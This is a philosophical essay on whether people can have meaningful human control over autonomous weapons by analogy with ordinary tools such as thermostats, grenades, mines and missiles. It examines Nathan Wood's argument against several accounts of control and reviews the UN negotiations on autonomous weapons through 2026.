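# Human control of tools as a model for meaningful human control of autonomous systems

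## What meaningful human control means and why tools are offered as its model

Meaningful human control is the kind and degree of control that people must have over a system for its use to be acceptable and for someone to answer for the results. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and its users still disagree about what such control consists of. Some philosophers model it on the control people have over ordinary tools. People control hammers, thermostats, grenades and guided missiles, often without being able to intervene after setting them in motion, and these philosophers think people can control autonomous systems in the same way.

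Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, defends that view in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, and two of his examples show the range of cases it has to cover. In the first, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it adjusts the heating and air conditioning through the day without anyone approving each change. In the second, a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square, D-14, and sends in an anti-tank weapon that finds its own targets there. The soldier knows that the weapon is poor at telling a tank from a bulldozer, and cannot steer it or call it back once it is on its way.

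Few people would deny that the person controls the thermostat. Wood says, for much the same reason, that the soldier controls the weapon. Others find this second claim far harder to accept, because the soldier picked neither the particular vehicle nor the moment of the strike.

### The terms

A technical artefact, or "tool" in everyday language, is an object that people make to use for some purpose, such as a hammer or a missile. An autonomous system is one that, once activated, carries out a task by responding to its surroundings without further human input. A plain thermostat barely qualifies, and a critic might call it merely automatic. Wood responds by imagining a thermostat that senses how warm he feels, allows for a thick sweater or the sun through the window, and improves its readings by machine learning. He maintains that he controls this thermostat even though he could not easily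 say why it lowered the heating at a given moment.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after activation, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. Wood takes this definition from the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and he reads it broadly to include weapons that are mechanical or computerised, with or without artificial intelligence, and lethal or not. Some have been in service for years, such as anti-missile defences, which often fire with no human taking part in the individual shot. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator of a remotely operated drone can make every decision about targets and force. A drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon.

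In September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a narrower description. It covers only lethal systems, described as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the human operator. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), regards the wording as a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded, for example, a military weather station whose data a missile battery can use but does not need. The looser phrase may include such things. Sari describes a network in which one sensor spots a candidate target, another node confirms it and a third fires, with the roles changing as circumstances change. It may not be possible to say beforehand which parts of that network make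 up the weapon. A hammer's boundaries are clear, but anyone who applies the tool comparison to a network must first decide what the soldier is supposed to control.

Military usage distinguishes three positions for the human:

- **In the loop:** a human takes part in each decision.
- **On the loop:** the system works without human input, but a human can override it while it runs.
- **Off the loop:** no human can guide or stop the system after release.

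Wood is on the loop with his thermostat as long as he can walk over and change the setting. He also considers a version that he can adjust only early in the morning, which puts him off the loop for the rest of the day. With the weapon in D-14, humans are off the loop from the start. The comparison with tools is needed for systems that leave humans off the loop, since a human can still intervene in the others.

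### Where the phrase came from

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted such control over "individual attacks" but hardly explained what would make it meaningful. Wood complains that the early papers offer only a passing conception of it.

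Heather Roff and Moyes (2016) supplied more of the reasoning in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva. They began from two premises:

1. People broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
2. A human who simply presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

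The second premise, which has been in use longer, distinguishes control from mere presence. A person can be in the loop and approve every strike without controlling anything. Wood accepts this. It does not follow that presence is unnecessary, and a defender of off-the-loop systems has to establish that on other grounds.

Roff and Moyes used "meaningful" as a placeholder for content that policy-makers still had to work out. They left open whether people need control over the technology or over the wider situation of its use, and how far a human may be from the act in distance or time. They said that control increases when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, and when the user understands the outcome sought, the technology and the setting in which it will work. It also increases when someone acts while the information is still current, when a human, a process or another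 system can intervene in time, and when some person is accountable.

That paper already makes the comparison with tools. Roff and Moyes treat technology as "a tool for translating user intent into outcomes", which is why they think the user's information matters so much. They also recommend that lawyers view autonomous weapons "as tools, and not as agents", so that a commander answers for them under existing rules. But they draw a stricter conclusion than Wood does, that a weapon may not pass from one attack to the next unless a human makes a fresh legal judgement and orders it to. The effect of this rule depends on what counts as one attack. In the law of armed conflict, a single attack can include several uses of force against several objects, and Roff and Moyes concede that its limits in space and time are partly open. One order may cover the whole mission in D-14 if the mission is a single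 attack, but if each vehicle is a separate attack, the soldier has released a weapon that nobody is entitled to use in that way.

Wood argues that if control over "individual attacks" means control over every strike, the requirement rules out anti-missile defences that armies already use and few people object to. It could also count against munitions that scatter several warheads over an area. He calls such a reading a ban in disguise, though some campaigners openly wanted a ban. Human Rights Watch said in 2016 that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee meaningful control.

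### How the phrase spread and what replaced it at the UN

Many states that did not want a ban quickly adopted the new phrase "meaningful human control". Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons. The phrase allowed for some autonomous functions, provided that people could control them. Diplomats and the public could understand it without technical training. It also avoided the need to define "autonomy", which earlier discussions had failed to do.

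The concept of meaningful human control then spread well beyond weapons. The handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce applies it to automated vehicles, decision-support systems, robots in medicine and care, and artificial intelligence in general. They describe difficulties like the soldier's. A driver in a partly automated car may have too little time to take over when the automation reaches its limits, and recruitment software may steer the decisions of the people who are supposed to be using it. They also warn against overrating human control, since self-driving cars, unlike human drivers, are never drunk. They leave the exact meaning of "meaningful human control" open.

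The term "meaningful human control" fell out of favour at the UN, where talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. By 2025 the experts' drafts used "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. Wood thinks that some states had probably come to see the older term as too political, and that the idea behind it survived the change. The disagreement also continued, and delegates spent part of their September 2025 session on what the new term meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). At a consultation in January 2026, one delegation was still using both terms, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

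The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it to a preparatory meeting and said that it included a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures for putting this into practice. Russia's delegate also called human control important, but added that each state should decide on its forms and methods, which would let each state settle for itself what control is. Both statements appear in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

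The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of 21 November. Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch (2026), had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, and that the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were dropped on the last night after Russia objected. The instrument's legal status remains open. The expert group may recommend making it a binding protocol. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that this possibility was "not closed".

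The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to any other weapon. But states have not yet agreed on rules specific to autonomous weapons, or on a test of meaningful human control that a commander could use to determine whether the soldier controls the weapon in D-14.

### The argument from tools

Wood's answer rests on an argument that he does not number. Set out in order, it runs as follows:

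1. People control many technical artefacts without overseeing them while they work.
2. Autonomous systems, weapons included, are technical artefacts of this kind.
3. People can therefore control autonomous systems without overseeing them while they work.

Wood supports the first premise with familiar cases. A soldier who lays an anti-tank mine is usually somewhere else when it explodes. A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance from the person who launched it, and a gun crew cannot call back a long-range shell. Wood argues that if control had to be direct and continuous, using any of these weapons would be morally problematic in itself, which he thinks it clearly is not.

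The second premise depends on Wood's view that machines do not decide or choose anything. A machine takes in input, executes a process and delivers an output. In his account, this is also true of artificial intelligence, even when the process is probabilistic and the same input can lead to a range of outputs. On this view there is no second agent between the soldier and the strike, so Wood describes autonomous weapons as a new generation of stand-off weapons, which let a soldier strike from a distance. The user must take more precautions beforehand as the distance and delay increase, but Wood sees no point at which distance or delay alone ends control. He excludes systems that continue learning in the field, because his argument assumes that humans keep ultimate control over the program.

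Wood concludes only that people can have control in this way. He also requires the user to be competent, which means knowing the system well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and to narrow the possibilities in advance. He does not claim that using such weapons is right whenever someone controls them, as other legal and moral principles may still forbid it.

Critics object mainly to the second premise, particularly the words "of this kind". Everyone in this dispute accepts that an autonomous weapon is an artefact, but it also makes selections, in that it settles something the human left open, such as the moment of the strike, the object struck, what counts as a target, or the means. Users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*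 (2026). A gun crew aims its shell at a place that somebody chose, whereas the soldier in Wood's example chooses an area and a type of vehicle, and the weapon's sensors and software determine the rest.

Roff and Moyes saw an early form of the difficulty in 2016, when they warned that autonomy might let a weapon strike objects that are far apart and share only a class of target, leaving the commander knowing less about the surroundings of each strike. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven added in 2018 that such weapons cannot respond to the moral reasons of the people behind them. If the critics are right, control over mines, missiles and shells does not carry over to the weapon in D-14, because a person decided to release it but nobody chose which vehicle it would hit.

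## How to tell whether a person controls an ordinary tool

Wood begins by claiming that people control many tools without overseeing them in operation. Most people would agree that this is true of a thermostat, but it is harder to say what makes it true. In *The contours of control*, Joshua Shepherd (2013) complained that philosophers had no general account of control. He said they usually described one specific kind, such as managerial or attentional control, briefly while discussing their main interest.

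There are at least five tests of whether a person controls a tool. Most of the people who devised them were thinking about free will, human action or technology in general, not weapons. The tests give the same result for many everyday tools but different results for a grenade that has left the soldier's hand, so which test is right matters to Wood's claim.

### Power over the tool and readiness to intervene

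Daniel Dennett gave a simple test in *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will. A controls B if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A driver can control her car without being able to make it fly, because flying is not one of a car's normal states. The test also allows for degrees of control. If the steering jams so that the car turns only to the right, the driver has lost some control but can still brake.

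Someone who flies a model aeroplane by radio passes this test, because she can make it climb, turn or land as she likes. Once the plane is out of radio range she fails, even if it stays on the course she wanted. Her earlier commands still explain where the plane is heading, but she can no longer change its course. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) distinguishes causation from control, using as examples remote control and ballistic trajectories, the paths of things that are thrown or fired and then move without further steering. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight, but by the definition in *Elbow Room* she controls the stone only until she lets go.

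Dennett's definition concerns what a person can do to the tool, even if she is doing nothing to it at the moment. Harry Frankfurt had already described such a case in *The Problem of Action* (1978). A driver lets his car coast downhill under gravity alone. He is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the brake or the wheel. Frankfurt thought the driver was still guiding the car because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively (quoted by Carter).

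So for Frankfurt, a driver guides the car only if he is both prepared and able to intervene. If he falls asleep on the same hill, the brake is still under his foot and the car may follow exactly the same path, but he is not guiding it because he is no longer prepared to intervene. A driver who is awake but whose brakes and steering have failed is not guiding the car either, because he cannot intervene.

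Frankfurt was mainly interested in which bodily movements are actions. The pupils of the eye widen when the light fades, and this movement serves a purpose, but the person does not guide it, so it is not something the person does. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) wants to build a whole account of action on this idea. Its main rivals are causal theories, according to which a movement is an action if a mental state such as an intention causes it in the right way. Di Nucci thinks philosophers should stop trying to rescue these theories because they do not capture the basic intuition that control is what distinguishes actions from other movements.

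### The control that responsibility requires

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza approached control by asking when people are morally responsible for what they do. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they describe a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. The learner wants to go right and steers the car that way. The instructor does nothing, but if she had tried to go any other way, he would have used his own controls to turn the car right.

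The car went right because the learner steered it right, although she could not have made it go any other way. Fischer and Ravizza say that she has guidance control of the car but not *regulative control*, the power to guide it in different ways. They think that responsibility requires only guidance control. By Dennett's definition she has much less control, because the car can go left and she cannot make it do so.

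The example only partly supports the case for control without oversight. It shows that a person can have control without the power to bring about a different result, but it doesn't show that she can have control without being present, because the learner has her hands on the wheel throughout.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for guidance control before adapting them. The process that leads a person to act, which philosophers call the *mechanism*, must be "moderately reason-responsive", and it must be the person's own. The mechanism here is human, although the paper later counts machines as part of it.

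Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness to reasons into *receptivity*, which is recognising them, and *reactivity*, which is acting on them. Their requirement for receptivity is stricter. A person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and intelligible pattern. Reactivity requires only that, in some possible situation, the same mechanism would lead the person to act on a good reason to do otherwise.

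Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who recognises a reason to act but can hardly react to it. He sees that someone in the street needs help, and he acknowledges that he ought to give it and could do so without serious risk, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult for him to go out. Powerful drugs, some brain injuries and coercive threats can excuse people on similar grounds.

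We consider possible situations only to learn what the mechanism is like, and the person does not have to be able to bring them about. The learner therefore passes this test of control. If she had seen a child on the road to the right, her way of deciding would have led her to turn the wheel to the left, whatever the instructor then did with his own controls.

To own a mechanism, a person must have taken responsibility for it. She must see that her choices affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects, and her evidence must support these beliefs. Someone who acts after brainwashing or subliminal persuasion does not meet this condition. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does meet it, because he knew the coin was random when he decided to rely on it and so has to answer for the choice. Chance within a method does not remove a person's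 control over the choice if he knowingly adopted the method.

A person can also have guidance control over events outside the body. Fischer and Ravizza require a responsive mechanism and a result that depends on what the person does. Roughly, the result would not have happened if the person had moved differently and nothing else had caused it instead. Someone who deliberately throws a stone through a window can have guidance control over the breaking of the window, even though the stone was out of her reach when it hit the glass.

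### Repeatable success

Shepherd gives an example of a lucky success. Frankie, a baseball player who nearly always strikes out, shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and swings as hard as he can. The ball lands just beyond the fence. His intention causes the swing and the swing causes the home run, as he planned. But if the pitch had been slightly faster or an inch higher, or if his arms had been a little more tired, he would almost certainly have missed. Shepherd concludes that Frankie exercised a small degree of control in swinging, but none in hitting the home run.

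He turns this thought into a measure. First, take the person's intention, which contains a plan. Next, choose a large set of relevant circumstances in which the person has that intention and tries to carry it out. Then count how often the result matches the plan closely enough. The degree of control is the success rate:

control = number of successes ÷ number of attempts

In Shepherd's example, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, so his control is 0.11 if only a bullseye counts as success. He gets within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control is 0.46 by the one-inch standard and 0.82 by the five-inch standard. None of these is Bill's real or total degree of control. Shepherd thinks everyday remarks about how much control someone has "as a dart player" do not refer to anything precise.

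The attempts in the set are hypothetical, so a person can have control the first time she tries something, provided she would succeed often enough in similar circumstances. Whether she has control depends heavily on which circumstances are included. In what Shepherd calls narrow control, only the person's condition varies, such as her attention and fatigue. In wide control, her surroundings vary too. An amateur darts player may throw well in his own pub with his own darts but badly anywhere else, while a professional throws well almost everywhere. Shepherd also distinguishes situations in which fear or desire interferes. His basketball player Nic makes 91 per cent of his free throws but keeps missing when the game depends on it.

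Shepherd finds it plausible to treat the relevant tools around a person as an extension of her body, so on this account a good hammer would add to a carpenter's control much as a steady hand does.

A single result is a poor guide to this kind of control. Shepherd discusses Becky, who wants to put a basketball through the hoop without touching the rim. One shot hits the back of the rim, bounces oddly and drops in, while another comes closer to what she planned but rolls out. Shepherd denies that she exercised more control over the shot that scored. Control also requires that success come about in the way it normally does for that person. In a case Shepherd takes from Donald Davidson, a man shoots at his victim and misses badly, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which tramples the victim to death. The man did not control the killing, because that way of succeeding would hardly ever work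 again.

The measure's weakness is that someone has to choose the circumstances. An army that tests its grenade throwers on an open range by day will get higher figures than one that tests them in a street at night. Shepherd accepts that both sets of figures can be correct. But the circumstances that matter most for judging whether somebody controls a tool are those in which they will use it.

### Knowing how to use the tool

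The philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas explain how people use artefacts in terms of *use plans*, most fully in *Technical Functions* (2010). A use plan is a series of considered actions in which a person handles one or more objects to reach a goal. The plan for an electric kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Designers develop the plan along with the object and convey it through instructions, training or the shape of a handle. A person uses an object well if she follows a plan that she has good reason to think will achieve her goal with that object in those conditions.

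This test differs from Dennett's. Someone who turns a water extinguisher on a pan of burning oil can start, stop and aim the jet as he wants, so he has full power over the extinguisher. But he does not know that its use plan excludes burning oil, and the water spreads the fire. A cook who knows this and covers the pan with a lid understands better how to use her tool, even though it is simpler.

Roff and Moyes say that users need similar knowledge of the outcome, the device and the setting. They point out that a device can work predictably and still produce unpredictable results, because the results also depend on where someone uses it. They want designers to plan for "the practical user" rather than an ideal user in a laboratory, and to make systems that fail safely, since all tools break. They add that if the user's goal changes during use, control would require that the system can be adjusted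 to the new goal.

These demands are looser than they may sound. Roff and Moyes say that each element enhances control, but they do not claim that their list is complete or final. The timely intervention they ask for does not have to come from a human, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

Control may not require knowledge at all. J. Adam Carter and Shepherd argue that control excludes luck without the help of knowledge. They reject the recent theories they examine, which hold that control is more than accident because it involves knowledge, either of facts or of how to do something. If they are right, a person who gets reliable results from a tool controls it even if her beliefs about it fall short of knowledge. Her knowledge would still matter to a supervisor who must decide beforehand whether to let her use the tool, because it is often the best available evidence that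 she will succeed.

### Open and closed loops

Engineers call a device *open-loop* if it runs without measuring its results. A garden sprinkler on a timer, for example, runs for twenty minutes at six every morning, even in the rain. A *closed-loop* device measures its results, compares them with a goal and acts on the difference.

The simple thermostat is the standard example. A person sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it switches the heating on when the room cools to, say, 71 degrees and off at 73. The person sets the goal, and the device determines when the heating runs. If the boiler starts at 10:14, nobody chose that minute, which depended on the weather and on whether someone had left the door open.

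When engineers say that a thermostat controls the temperature, they mean that it regulates the temperature through a closed feedback loop. Whether a person controls the thermostat is a separate question. The pupils of the eye also adjust through a closed loop, but nobody controls that loop.

Wood passes all five tests with an ordinary thermostat. He can move the setting anywhere in its range, and he can get up and change it whenever he feels cold. He chose the temperature for his own reasons. The room is near 72 degrees almost every day of the year, and he knows what the dial is for. He loses nothing he cares about by leaving the timing to the device. If he ran the boiler by hand, he would decide minute by minute when it ran, and the room would probably be less comfortable.

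This creates a difficulty for anyone who measures control by how much a person decides, because leaving something to a device can increase a person's control over the result she wants. Suppose Wood replaces the thermostat with a timer that runs the boiler for twenty minutes every hour. He has now chosen when the boiler starts and stops, but on a very cold day the temperature falls to 60 degrees. By Shepherd's measure he has less control over the temperature than before, because the closed loop corrected for changes in the weather and the timer does not.

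The tests begin to give different results for the version that Wood can adjust only early in the morning. For the rest of the day he has no power over the setting and cannot step in, so he fails both Dennett's test and Frankfurt's, but few people would say his heating was out of control.

### A thrown grenade

A grenade is a better example for separating the tests, because nobody can adjust it after the throw and the result matters far more. Its fuse burns for four or five seconds regardless of what happens nearby. Suppose a trained soldier stands twenty metres from an open window, checks what she can see of the room and throws the grenade.

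| Test | Grenade in her hand | Grenade in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Power over its states | Passes | Fails, because she cannot turn, stop or delay it |
| Readiness to intervene | Passes | Fails, because she is in no position to intervene |
| Guidance control | Passes | Passes, because the result depends on a throw she made for her own reasons |
| Repeatable success | Passes if she would usually get it through the window | Passes on the same condition, since the rate already covers the flight |
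| Knowledge of use | Passes if she knows the grenade and the setting | Passes, but she cannot act on anything new she learns |

The accounts disagree partly about time. Dennett and Frankfurt describe a relation that holds or fails to hold at each moment, and two seconds into the grenade's flight it no longer holds. The other accounts can treat the throw and its result as one action, which the soldier performed well or badly. She may have controlled the throw without controlling the grenade in flight, and "the soldier controls the grenade" could refer to either kind of control.

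Whether a person can control a tool without overseeing it while it operates therefore depends on which reasonable test we apply. An ordinary thermostat passes all the tests, so it can't settle the question. Wood instead argues that if control had to be continuous, using artillery or mines would be wrong in itself, which it is not.

Someone who prefers Frankfurt's test can answer this argument by agreeing that throwing a grenade is sometimes acceptable but denying that the reason is control of the grenade in flight. On this view, the throw is acceptable because the soldier looked before throwing and because not much can change in a small room within five seconds, so an overseer would have almost nothing to do. This justification weakens as the time and area grow, because more can happen that an overseer would want to act on. Roff and Moyes's requirement that people act while their information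 is still current has a similar effect. Wood, by contrast, denies that delay or distance alone can end control.

Wood's claim would be stronger if it rested on repeatable success. By Shepherd's measure, a soldier who would reliably succeed without a chance to intervene has as much control as she needs. But the measure also creates a problem for Wood, because anything that may go wrong between the release and the result lowers the success rate, and a person who cannot intervene cannot correct for it. Delay and distance therefore reduce control whenever they let in more disturbances than the tool or the user's preparations can handle.

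### Controlling a tool and controlling its effects

Wood's second defence is to separate control of a tool from control of its effects. He says that someone who chooses a tool that carries some risk does not control the outcomes, but may still control the tool. He adds that people never fully control outcomes, and that at most they control their actions and the processes they set in motion.

In Wood's main example, which also involves a grenade, enemy soldiers are firing from a building and a grenadier cannot reliably shoot back. A grenade is the best and perhaps only way to stop them, and the threat is serious enough to justify some risk to civilians. The grenadier throws it into the building, wanting to hit only the enemy soldiers. He knows civilians may be inside but thinks it unlikely. If the blast kills a civilian, Wood calls it bad luck with a weapon that spreads its harm somewhat at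 random, and he holds that the grenadier had meaningful control of the grenade throughout.

Wood treats fragments the same way. Soldiers who use a fragmentation weapon control where and when they use it and what precautions they take, but they cannot predict how the pieces will scatter. Wood thinks they still have control. When the unpredictability is a problem, he treats it as a matter of distinction rather than control. The principle of distinction, part of the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and forbids weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.

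The distinction between a tool and its effects is useful, but it is less fixed than Wood makes it seem. Suppose that the grenadier gets the grenade through the window in 90 of 100 comparable attempts, and that 20 of every 100 comparable buildings have a civilian in the room. If he plans only to get the grenade into the room, his control is 0.90. If he plans to do so without harming a civilian, and his accuracy doesn't depend on whether a civilian is inside, his control is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. His skill and the throw are the same in both cases, but his control is lower in the second because that plan includes more of the throw's effects.

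Perfect aim would raise the second figure only to 0.80. To do better, the grenadier would have to find out more about who is in the building. Wood describes him as wanting to hit the enemies and only the enemies, so on Shepherd's account the lower figure is the relevant one. The presence of civilians directly affects how much control he has over what he is trying to do, and cannot be set aside as a mere effect.

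A soldier using a grenade has almost no control over where a single fragment lands, because nobody could aim one at a chosen spot. But she may have excellent control over keeping nearly all the fragments within a certain distance of the explosion, because the grenade's design makes that result repeatable. Whether her control is good enough depends on which of these results her plan requires.

Wood argues that nearly every action risks an unwanted outcome, so if such a risk removed control, people would control almost nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete control over outcomes. But most advocates of meaningful human control want something closer to a certain degree of control over particular outcomes, such as a high probability that no civilian will be harmed, and Wood's argument does not answer that demand.

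### Whether a reckless shooter controls the gun

Wood's most extreme example of the distinction is a man who fires blindly into the air. Wood concedes that the man has no meaningful control over where the bullets land, but insists that he "very clearly" has meaningful human control over the weapon and is exercising it in a grossly negligent and criminal way.

Most of the tests support Wood about the gun. The shooter can aim it elsewhere, put the safety catch on, unload it or stop firing at any moment. If he intends only to fire into the air, he will succeed almost every time. The shooter's behaviour also comes from his own decision, which may be Wood's best point, though Wood does not spell it out. If a seizure tightens a man's finger on the trigger, we excuse him because he does not control the gun. The reckless shooter has no such excuse, because he could have aimed at something safe or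 not fired at all. Denying that he controls the gun would come close to excusing him in the same way.

The tests support Wood less clearly when we consider where the bullets go. The shooter cannot change a bullet's path after it leaves the barrel, and his success rate at hitting any particular spot is close to zero. He does not know who is standing where the bullets will come down, so he lacks the understanding of the setting that Roff and Moyes require. He is also not following a sensible use plan for a gun, since none would include firing it blindly.

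Wood also argues against anyone who denies that the shooter is in control. If blind fire meant a loss of control, he says, then so would any wind that pushes a bullet off course, and control would require "sunny skies and fair weather". But a marksman can judge the wind and correct for it, and if she does this well she will still hit the target most of the time. On Shepherd's account, wind is one of the circumstances across which her control is measured, and it may lower her success rate from, say, 0.95 to 0.90. The blind shooter has no target to correct towards. One can therefore deny that he controls where his bullets land and still accept that a marksman can control hers on a windy day. Wood's argument works only against people who think that control is either complete or absent.

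A more serious objection is that this view makes control too easy to have. Supporters of meaningful human control want it to be a safeguard, but if a man firing blindly into the air has it, then requiring it doesn't protect the people he might hit. The claim that he has control also fits badly with Wood's agreement elsewhere that a person who presses a "fire" button without understanding the situation may lack meaningful control. The blind shooter understands his gun, but he knows no more than the button-presser about whom he will hit.

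Wood's reply has to rest on his requirement that users be competent, meaning that they can foresee the outcomes and know how to narrow them. This excludes both a child who finds a loaded gun and a soldier whose commander hands him an unfamiliar weapon without training.

The competence requirement less clearly excludes the reckless shooter. An experienced marksman who fires into the air knows that the bullets will come down somewhere, and he knows how to limit where they land, for instance by firing into a bank of earth, but he ignores this knowledge. If competence means only having the knowledge, he is competent and the objection stands. Elsewhere, Wood describes competent users as people who know the limitations of their systems and respond to them "accordingly". By this stricter standard the shooter is not competent and control becomes a real safeguard, but then Wood cannot also say that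 the shooter has meaningful control of his weapon.

Wood could keep his verdict on the shooter by treating control as only a minimum condition, which he allows it may be, and leaving other rules to forbid reckless use. People who want more from the concept can use Shepherd's distinction between the control a person possesses and the control she exercises. A marksman who hits his target nine times out of ten on a shooting range possesses a great deal of control over where his bullets go, but he exercises almost none when he fires blindly into the air. A training certificate is evidence that someone possesses control of a tool, but only the facts of a particular use can show whether she exercised it.

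## Which artefact to compare an autonomous system with

Wood compares autonomous weapons with mines, missiles and artillery. Other writers compare them with trained dogs or child soldiers and are much less confident that people can control them. The choice of comparison largely determines how controllable a writer judges the weapons to be, so writers need to give a reason for it.

An argument from analogy starts with a case people agree about and carries the verdict over to a disputed one. For the soldier who sends a weapon into map square D-14, it has four steps:

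1. A gun crew controls the shell it fires.
2. The crew has this control because of certain features of the case.
3. The soldier's case has the same features.
4. The soldier therefore controls the weapon in D-14.

Writers tend to leave out the second step, which is to show that control depends on what the two artefacts have in common. Soldiers launch both shells and autonomous weapons, both explode, and nobody can call either back, but none of this explains why a crew has control of its shell. If the crew has control because it worked out where the shell would land, the comparison holds only if the soldier who launches the autonomous weapon has worked out something equivalent. Likewise, a difference counts against the comparison only if control depends on it, so it is not enough to point out that an autonomous weapon contains a computer and a plain shell does not.

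Wood does not need an analogy for one part of his argument. Some critics claim that nobody controls a weapon without overseeing it. A single clear example of control without oversight refutes them, even if it does not resemble an autonomous weapon. The gun crew may well be such an example, but Wood still needs the second and third steps to show that the soldier controls the weapon in D-14.

### Six comparisons

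The tests for ordinary tools suggest five features to compare. The first two are what the human fixes in advance and what the device then fixes, which together show how much of the result came from the human's plan. The third is whether the human can recall the device, which matters to anyone who, like Frankfurt, ties control to readiness to intervene. The fourth is how far the device's effects reach in space and time, which limits how much can go wrong and so affects the success rate that Shepherd measures. The fifth is the origin of the behaviour. If designers specified it, a user can look up the rule in a manual, but if the device or animal learned it from examples, the user has to infer the rule from past behaviour.

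In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes a shorter list for weapons: time, geography and discernment. Cook considers the standard of meaningful human control useless, and perhaps harmful, without some refinement like this.

The table applies the five features to six common comparisons, with Wood's weapon in the last row.

| Comparison | What the human fixes | What the device, animal or child fixes | Can anyone recall it? | How far its effects reach | Specified or learned |
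|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range artillery | Aim point, shell and moment of firing | Nothing, though wind scatters the shells | No | One impact area, soon after firing | Specified |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Usually the particular target and the moment of launch | Its path as the target moves | Usually not | One target within range, soon after launch | Usually specified |
| Anti-tank mine | Place, trigger and sometimes a cut-off time | Which vehicle, and when | Only if someone goes back to it or has a remote switch | A short distance, for days or years | Specified |
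| Spring gun | Place, wire and line of fire | Which person or animal, and when | Only if someone goes back to disarm it | One line of fire, for as long as it stays loaded | Specified |
| Trained dog | Training, place and command | Route, object and response | Often, within earshot | As far as it runs | Learned |
| Child soldier | Orders, rifle and place | Whom to shoot, when, and whether to obey | By an order, unreliably | As far as the child goes | Learned |
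| Weapon in D-14 | Map square, time and type of vehicle | Which vehicles, in what order, and when | No | The whole square, for the length of the mission | Specified, or learned before release |

Artillery matches the weapon in D-14 on recall but not on selection. The crew picks a place and a moment, and a plain shell does not respond to what is on the ground. It will land in the chosen place even if the tank has driven away or a bus has driven up. When a well-aimed shell kills the wrong person, it is usually because something at that place changed or escaped the crew's notice. The weapon in D-14 can do better than the shell in that it will not fire at an empty field, but it may fire at a bulldozer on a track that the soldier has never looked at.

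The fire-and-forget missile is harder to classify. Usually a soldier selects one vehicle and launches the missile, which follows the vehicle if it moves. Rebecca Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, sorts weapons into inert, automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous, and classes most fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous. A human must still act before such a missile has a target or attacks it.

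Other missiles can search for a target after launch. Wood gives his imagined anti-tank weapon the kind of radar that a real missile, Brimstone, carries. He then faces a dilemma. A missile that follows a vehicle the soldier chose is a good example of control, but it doesn't find its own target, which is the feature in dispute. If the missile does find its own target, a critic will doubt that anyone controls it, for the same reason she doubts that anyone controls the weapon in D-14.

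The anti-tank mine is a better comparison for Wood than the shell or the missile. A soldier decides where to place it, but its trigger mechanism determines which vehicle it destroys and when. Writers disagree about how to classify it. Crootof classifies a plain landmine as an automated weapon, because it responds predictably to a preset trigger and does not "select" targets in her sense of the word. Frank Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field*, agrees about tripwire mines but thinks that anti-tank mines with sensors have a crude kind of autonomy.

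Sauer's example is the PARM, a German mine from the Cold War. It stands beside a road and fires an armour-piercing warhead into the side of a tank when the tank compresses a thin fibre-optic cable. A car can cross the cable safely, but a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre might set the mine off, because the pebble would concentrate the lorry's weight on one spot. If selection means settling something that the human left open, both the PARM and a simple pressure plate select.

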